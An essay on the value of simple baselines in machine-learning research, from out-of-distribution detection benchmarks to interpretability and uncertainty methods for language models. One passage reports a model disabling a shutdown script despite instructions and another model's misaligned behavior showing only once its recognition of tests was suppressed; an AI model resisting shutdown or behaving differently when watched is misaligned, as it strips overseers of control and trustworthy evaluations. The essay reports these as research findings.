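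There were eventually so many methods that researchers needed a common test. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), including Hendrycks, built *OpenOOD*, a shared codebase with 35 methods and nine benchmarks. Of the 22 methods that came from OOD detection, 12 have the same form as the MSP: they compute a score from an already trained classifier. Yang, Wang and colleagues found that such methods were generally no worse than those that require special training. In the next version of OpenOOD, Zhang and colleagues, who did not include Hendrycks, wrote that the subject had attracted hundreds of papers and called the 2016 paper "seminal". In its March 2026 edition, the website Paper Digest ranked a later paper by Hendrycks and colleagues, on MaxLogit, 13th among the most influential papers of a 2022 conference.

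### Advice on starting a subfield

Hendrycks later wrote *Devising ML Metrics*, which gives general advice on how to get researchers to work on a neglected problem. He published it through the Center for AI Safety, the research organization he directs. Thomas Woodside, the center's first employee, helped draft it in 2022.

They argue that metrics drive machine learning, so anyone who wants to popularize a subfield must first define a metric that tracks progress on its problem. The paper that introduces the benchmark should include a trivial baseline and a modified method that performs better. This shows other researchers that progress is possible and makes the designers use their own benchmark, so they discover what is awkward about it.

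Hendrycks and Woodside have also complained that conference reviewers favor complicated methods and discourage simple ones that work. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2017) proposed training several networks separately and averaging their predictions. In the public reviews, one reviewer remarked that the method was neither significantly novel "nor very sophisticated", but still saw value in it and later raised the score. Another praised the experiments for showing that a simple method outperformed others. The first reviewer's remark reflects the attitude Hendrycks and Woodside describe, but the conference still accepted the paper. Presenting a simple method as a baseline may protect it from this criticism, because reviewers don't expect a baseline to be sophisticated.

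The 2016 paper follows only part of the advice:

| Advice | The 2016 paper |
|---|---|
| Include a trivial baseline | The MSP |
| Include a modified method that does better | The abnormality module |
| Use a standard metric with a clear floor and ceiling | AUROC, from 50 for chance to 100 |
| Publish usable code | Published with the paper |
| Avoid combining several kinds of data | Images, text and speech |
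| Report as few numbers as possible | Eleven tables of results |
| Start from low scores | AUROC of 95 for CIFAR-10 against scenes |
| Keep the benchmark fixed so results stay comparable | Researchers should choose their own datasets and networks |

The last four rows conflict with the advice, because the 2016 paper succeeded despite having several of the weaknesses that Hendrycks and Woodside warn about. They compare a benchmark's success to a product of many factors, so one serious weakness may prevent it from having any impact. For instance, they warn that researchers who see a score of 90% will assume there is little left to do.

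One possible reason is that later researchers removed the weaknesses themselves. Liang and colleagues tested only images, and their abstract reported a different measure, the share of unfamiliar images that a detector accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar ones. In the test where the MSP accepted 34.7% of unfamiliar images, its AUROC was 95.3. An AUROC that high left little room for improvement, so a new method could show a much larger gain on the measure in the abstract.

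That would make the advice more accurate about the field than about the paper. But we cannot tell from a single success which feature mattered, and Hendrycks drew his lessons partly from his own successes. A better test would include papers that offered a metric, a trivial baseline and an improved method but that nobody took up.

### Would the field have grown anyway?

The best reason to think so is that another group was already working on the problem. In November 2015, 11 months before the baseline, Bendale and Boult published *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*. Open-set recognition means sorting inputs into known classes while rejecting those that belong to none of them. Their method, OpenMax, computes the average logits for each class from the training images that the network classified correctly. If a new image's logits are unusually far from the averages for its likely classes, OpenMax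 moves some of those classes' probability to an extra class called "unknown".

Bendale and Boult compared OpenMax with a threshold on softmax probabilities, which they found helpful but "relatively weak". They used public pretrained networks and ImageNet pictures. Their paper already had a simple baseline, a better method and accessible materials. The survey that Hendrycks co-wrote describes OpenMax as concurrent with Hendrycks and Gimpel's paper, although OpenMax came out almost a year earlier.

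Yang, Wang and colleagues say that open-set recognition and OOD detection have identical motivations and differ only in how researchers test them. Open-set researchers usually train on some classes of a dataset and hold out the rest, so they need a specially trained classifier. OOD researchers train on the whole dataset and take unfamiliar images from elsewhere, so they can use an ordinary classifier. This convenience may help explain why OpenOOD contains 22 methods from OOD detection and only three from open-set recognition, though its developers chose methods partly based on whether their code was public. Convenience cannot be the full explanation, since Bendale and Boult had also used ordinary pretrained networks for open-set recognition.

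Interest in the reliability of deep learning was also rising. Researchers had shown by 2015 that networks could assign high confidence to images that people find meaningless, and this finding motivated both Bendale and Boult's work and Hendrycks and Gimpel's. The deep-ensembles researchers also tested their method on images from unknown classes, but one reviewer of their paper noted that they had not cited Hendrycks and Gimpel. They had apparently arrived at a similar test independently. Within about a year of the baseline's release, at least this one reviewer thought a paper on uncertainty should cite it.

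There is good evidence that Hendrycks and Gimpel's 2016 paper shaped how researchers study the detection of unfamiliar inputs. Liang and colleagues said they took their test setting from it, Zhang and colleagues followed its convention for the metrics, and many papers adopted its name for the task and compared their methods with the MSP. The evidence that the paper created the field is much weaker, and researchers would probably have studied the problem without it.

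### The cost of an easy benchmark

Those habits had drawbacks. For example, a detector could use photographic style as a shortcut, which ImageNet-OOD later removed. In *Detecting Semantic Anomalies*, Ahmed and Courville (2020) had already questioned the practical relevance of benchmarks that take their unfamiliar images from a second dataset. They argued that tests should focus on differences in meaning, chosen for a particular application. An object recognizer would then be tested on new kinds of objects rather than on photographs from a new source.

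The familiar and unfamiliar datasets can also share classes. Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, was one of the unfamiliar datasets in ODIN's tests. When Yang, Wang and colleagues prepared its 10,000 test images for OpenOOD, they removed 1,207 that belonged to CIFAR-10 classes. For CIFAR-100 they removed 2,502, a quarter of the set. If a classifier was trained on trucks, a detector should accept a picture of a truck as familiar, but a test that includes such pictures as unfamiliar counts this as a mistake.

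By 2022, methods scored above 99% on some benchmarks, and Yang, Wang and colleagues saw no value in moving from 99.2% to 99.4%. They also complained that some researchers reported only the datasets on which their methods did well. Zhang and colleagues found a flaw even in the first version of OpenOOD. Some classes appeared in both the outliers used for training and the unfamiliar test images, which turned the task into ordinary classification. For years, researchers had in effect defined the task by their choice of test sets. Zhang and colleagues looked for a mathematical definition of out-of-distribution data in earlier work, found none, and wrote their own.

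The field also narrowed the paper's original purpose, which included catching wrong answers on ordinary inputs. ODIN and Outlier Exposure addressed only unfamiliar inputs, and Jaeger and colleagues' comparison later showed the drawbacks of studying the two problems separately.

The 2016 paper is only partly responsible for the field's reliance on an easy test. Hendrycks and Gimpel advised researchers to vary their datasets and warned that results on images alone might not carry over to other kinds of data. Many researchers ignored this advice and kept using the easy test. Mostly from 2020 onward, the field corrected some of this by using harder test sets that resemble the training data and separate data for tuning.

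Its connection to AI safety also remained loose. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) matches specific causes of distribution shift with specific safety problems, and argues that methods for one can often address the other. *Concrete Problems* had presented distribution shift as a safety problem nine years earlier, but the survey still described two research communities and called for them to collaborate more closely.

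## Simple baselines in language-model and safety research

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, compared ordinary training with many methods designed for distribution shift. The classifiers learned from several kinds of picture, such as photographs and cartoons, and then faced a new kind, such as sketches. Every method had the same network and the same tuning budget on seven datasets, and ordinary training on the pooled pictures did about as well as the best specialized methods. Some of the gains in earlier papers had apparently come from comparisons with a poorly tuned baseline.

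The general advice is to build the simplest plausible method first, tune it as carefully as the new method, and add complexity only when it measurably improves results. This advice applies to anyone who proposes a method, whereas Hendrycks and Woodside's advice to include a trivial baseline was meant for benchmark designers.

### Reasons to start simple

In *Backing off towards simplicity* (2017), Smerity gave practical reasons for starting with a simple baseline. A fast baseline leaves time for many tuning runs. Bugs and wrong assumptions are easier to find in a simple model because it isn't powerful enough to perform well despite them. Adding components one at a time also shows how much each contributes, which a researcher can't tell after adding five at once. Smerity also complained that researchers tune their own models hard but copy the baseline's score from an older paper, partly because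 a strong baseline makes their own contribution look smaller.

Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave similar advice in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). They study the inner workings of neural networks, and they noticed that researchers in their field, including themselves, were biased toward "fancy" techniques. They recommend spending a few days on simple methods, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, before trying anything elaborate.

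In one of their examples, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of math problems in a computer terminal. The instructions warned that a shutdown would come before the last problem, and the model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked not to interfere. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority, rather than trying to preserve itself. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. They ended the investigation there, without examining the model's internals.

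Prompting a model and reading its transcripts does not always reveal misaligned behavior. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed none in one set of tests, because it had become good at recognizing tests. When researchers at Anthropic subtracted a vector associated with this recognition from the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally), the rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8%. According to the Google DeepMind team, the best vector came from a simple method that used a single pair of contrasting prompts. Sparse autoencoders, a more elaborate tool, did not beat it.

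### Prompts against sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns, without labels, to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Researchers hope that each feature matches a concept people can recognize, and they can try to steer the model by turning a feature up. For example, turning up a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature should make the model mention the bridge.

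In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared this with simpler ways of steering. They took 500 concepts from a public list of sparse-autoencoder features and used each method to try to make two Gemma 2 models include a given concept in their answers to ordinary instructions. Another language model gave each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so grades of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single 0 gives 0. Wu and colleagues also tested how well most of the methods detect a concept in a text.

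| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 92.9 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 93.8 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 94.2 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 69.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder, features chosen with labeled texts | 0.157 | 91.7 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 94.0 |
| Word counts | not tested | 91.4 |

LoRA trains a small set of added weights. ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method, learns one direction in the activations for both tasks. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of a text from the model's activations. The difference in means is even simpler to compute, since it is the average of the activations over texts with the concept minus the average over texts without it. This method beat the sparse autoencoder on both tasks.

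Prompting had an advantage because developers train these models to follow instructions. The quality of the feature labels also mattered. Wu and colleagues used labels that a language model had written, and they acknowledge that these often describe single words and miss broader ideas. Using labeled texts to choose features instead raised the autoencoder's detection score from 69.5 to 91.7 but did not improve steering.

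Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tried better labels for steering. They looked for features active on Stack Exchange posts with a particular tag, such as "baseball", and kept the best matches. With these features, sparse autoencoders steered the larger Gemma model nearly as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though still less well than prompting. The comparison somewhat favors the autoencoders, because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's original concepts. Prompting also did better on the new concepts, which suggests they were easier. Running LoRA on the new concepts would show how much of the gain is due to easier concepts.

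### Probes on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, with Nanda as senior author, tested whether probes work better when trained on sparse-autoencoder features. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. For each task, they trained five ordinary kinds of probe, including logistic regression, on a model's activations and tuned each over ten settings. They also trained logistic regression on the 16 or 128 autoencoder features that differed most between the two classes.

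They then tested whether adding the autoencoder probes to a practitioner's existing methods would help. For each task they picked the probe that did best on validation data and scored it on separate test data. With plenty of balanced data, they picked autoencoder probes for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Adding the autoencoder probes did not improve average performance when training examples were scarce or one class was rare, and these probes did worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed from the training texts. In one task, a single feature recognized the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 99, but its score fell to 64 on French translations because it responded only to the English words.

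An earlier report by researchers at Anthropic had found a slight advantage for autoencoder probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues showed how a weak baseline could produce one. When both kinds of probe used only the last token (a word or part of a word) of each text, the autoencoder probe won on 2.2% of datasets. Its share rose to 19.6% when it could use every token while the baseline still used only the last one, but fell to 8.7% when the baseline could also use the whole text. They concluded that researchers should put as much effort into optimizing the baseline as into optimizing the new method.

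### The probability of an answer

Language models have a close counterpart of the maximum softmax probability. A model writes its answer one token at a time and assigns a probability to each token. The probability of the whole answer is the product

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

where x is the question and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the answer. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the answer has a probability of 0.68. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) notes the parallel with classification and one complication: finding the most likely answer would require a search through possible sequences. In practice, researchers usually approximate it by taking the most likely token at each step.

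The score works much the same way on multiple-choice questions as it does on images. In *Reinforcement Inference* (2026), DeepSeek-v3.2 answered 12,032 questions from a hard general-knowledge test. The average probability of its chosen option was 0.554 when the answer was right and 0.249 when wrong.

The best-known alternative for open-ended questions is semantic entropy. This method samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes −Σ p_c log₂ p_c, where p_c is the share of answers in group c. Five answers with the same meaning give 0 bits. If two have the same meaning and the other three each have a different one, the result is 1.92 bits. The method takes several times as much compute as generating one answer, and usually needs a second model to compare the meanings.

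Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, argue that the extra work is often unnecessary. Entropy measures how widely a model's possible answers are spread. If a user cares only about whether the most likely answer is right, the matching measure of uncertainty is one minus that answer's probability, as in Chow's rule. In the paper's experiments, the probability of one answer matched or beat established measures, including semantic entropy, across a range of models and tasks. *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025), however, found that on open-ended questions no family of scores was best at both ranking answers and giving accurate probabilities.

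*Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) reports a case where semantic entropy flagged a wrong answer that token probabilities missed. A small Qwen model answered "D" to a multiple-choice question with a probability above 0.999, but five sampled answers were D, A, B, D and C. These results are hard to reconcile, because a model that gives "D" such a high probability would normally produce it in nearly every sample. The samples probably came from different settings, or something was wrong with the recorded probabilities. A baseline can fail because of its implementation, as happened when rounding error weakened the MSP.

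Both scores miss confident mistakes. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions. Models repeat many of these misconceptions consistently, so semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 58, while trained probes scored between 77 and 92.

Trained probes have a different weakness in that they can transfer poorly to new tasks. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) measured this with more than 2,000 probes in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, using a metric that is 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect ordering of answers by quality. On short answers from Llama 3.1 8B, the answer probability scored 0.57. The best probes reached 0.63 when their training questions came from the same datasets as the test questions, but none exceeded 0.35 when the training data came only from other tasks. The answer probability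 avoids this problem because it needs no training.

On long answers, such as summaries, the answer probability scored −0.01, no better than chance. One likely reason is that the product of the token probabilities shrinks with length, so a hundred tokens with a probability of 0.99 each give 0.37. A good summary can also take many forms, so a low probability may reflect only the choice of words. The best probes reached 0.32 on long answers with matching training data, but fell close to chance on most other data.

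### When the complex method wins

In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) applied the baseline rule to AI agents and found a reason to look inside the model. Their agent served simulated airline and retail customers, and only 64 of its 660 runs succeeded. It often gave up early and ended with a polite message, so nothing in the output signaled an error.

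Their detector records the agent's activations h just before each action and compares them with the mean μ and standard deviation σ from successful runs. The score for a step is

z = ‖(h − μ) / σ‖ / √d

where d is the number of activations, and the score for a run is its highest z. The detector needs examples of success but none of failure. Its AUROC was 78.7, against 64.0 for the length of the transcript and 55.1 for a measure of how far the text differed from that of successful runs. A language model acting as judge called 99% of the runs failures, and even its probabilities ranked them no better than chance.

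The strongest simple baseline was the number of steps, which scored 71.6. The activations beat it by about half as much as they beat transcript length, and the confidence intervals overlap. But step count was much less consistent across domains. It scored 76.9 on airline runs and 58.5 on retail runs, while the activations scored about 79 on both.

The winning method requires access to the model's internals, but it simply calculates a distance from an average. A probe trained on labeled failures did worse. Sparse features did not help either. On a related set of runs from the same benchmark, the best single feature scored 63, while the full set of activations scored 80. Precision was low. If 50 of 1,000 runs fail and the detector is allowed to flag 10% of the good ones, it flags about 95 good runs and 32 failures. Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend using the detector to decide which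 runs people should review first.

### Objections

A promising idea may at first perform worse than a baseline because researchers have had years to improve the baseline. Smerity gives the example of attention, a mechanism for weighting different parts of a network's input. Adding attention initially improved accuracy less than enlarging a network's hidden layer did, and for a while some people thought it unnecessary. It later became the core of the transformer, the design behind modern language models. An idea that performs poorly early on can also lose funding. Nanda's team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders because the results did not seem to justify the field's investment.

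This is a good reason not to treat one comparison as final, but it does not justify skipping it. Researchers can repeat the comparison as a method matures. Kantamneni and colleagues did this with eight autoencoder designs from 2023 and 2024, and found a slight upward trend that was not statistically significant. If attention's supporters had compared it only with weak networks, they would have learned less about what it still lacked.

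A baseline can also win because the metric is poor. Jørgensen and Hansen found that AxBench's automatic judge gave a 0 to some answers that clearly matched the target concept. In AxBench's detection test, simple word counts scored 91.4, so a method could do well by spotting words associated with the concept.

Naagarajan and Streif found a more extreme case when they tried to identify the step at which an agent's run went wrong. On one set of retail runs, a rule that always named the last step was right 96% of the time, while a method using activations was right 12% of the time. But when they replayed the failed runs, they found that only 11% had a step that made success impossible. In the others, the label marked the point where the agent gave up, which is usually near the end. The rule's high score had exposed a problem with the labels, which called for a better test. On failures with a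 verified step, the rule's accuracy fell to near chance.

Some research aims to understand models rather than to improve a score. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories. Nanda and colleagues accept that some researchers should work this way, though members of their team disagree about how many. They also consider sparse autoencoders useful for finding things nobody thought to look for, such as internal signs of whether a model knows facts about a person or place.

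They reply that claims of understanding should still lead to predictions that can fail. In one such test, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and asked colleagues who did not know the goal to find it. A simple method can compete in that test too. Kantamneni and colleagues used an autoencoder feature to discover that a standard grammar dataset contained many wrong labels, and later found that logistic regression revealed the same problem. The feature was still considerably better at classifying the mislabeled sentences, but they could measure that advantage only because they had run the baseline.

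### A procedure for researchers

1. Write down the decision that the result should inform, and choose a metric that fits it. Catching wrong answers and spotting unfamiliar inputs may need different metrics.
2. Score a rule that ignores the content, such as text length or "always the last step". If it does well, inspect the labels and the test data before building anything.
3. Try the cheapest plausible method, such as a better prompt, the answer probability or logistic regression. Read some of its mistakes and check for bugs, including rounding.
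4. Give this baseline the same data, inputs and tuning effort as the new method, and choose all settings on data kept separate from the final test.
5. Add one component at a time. Keep it only if the gain is larger than the variation between repeated runs and worth the extra cost.
6. Test both methods on data from a different source, and report results for each group as well as the average.
7. Publish the baseline's results even if it wins. If the new idea still seems promising, record the size of the gap and run the same test on the next version.
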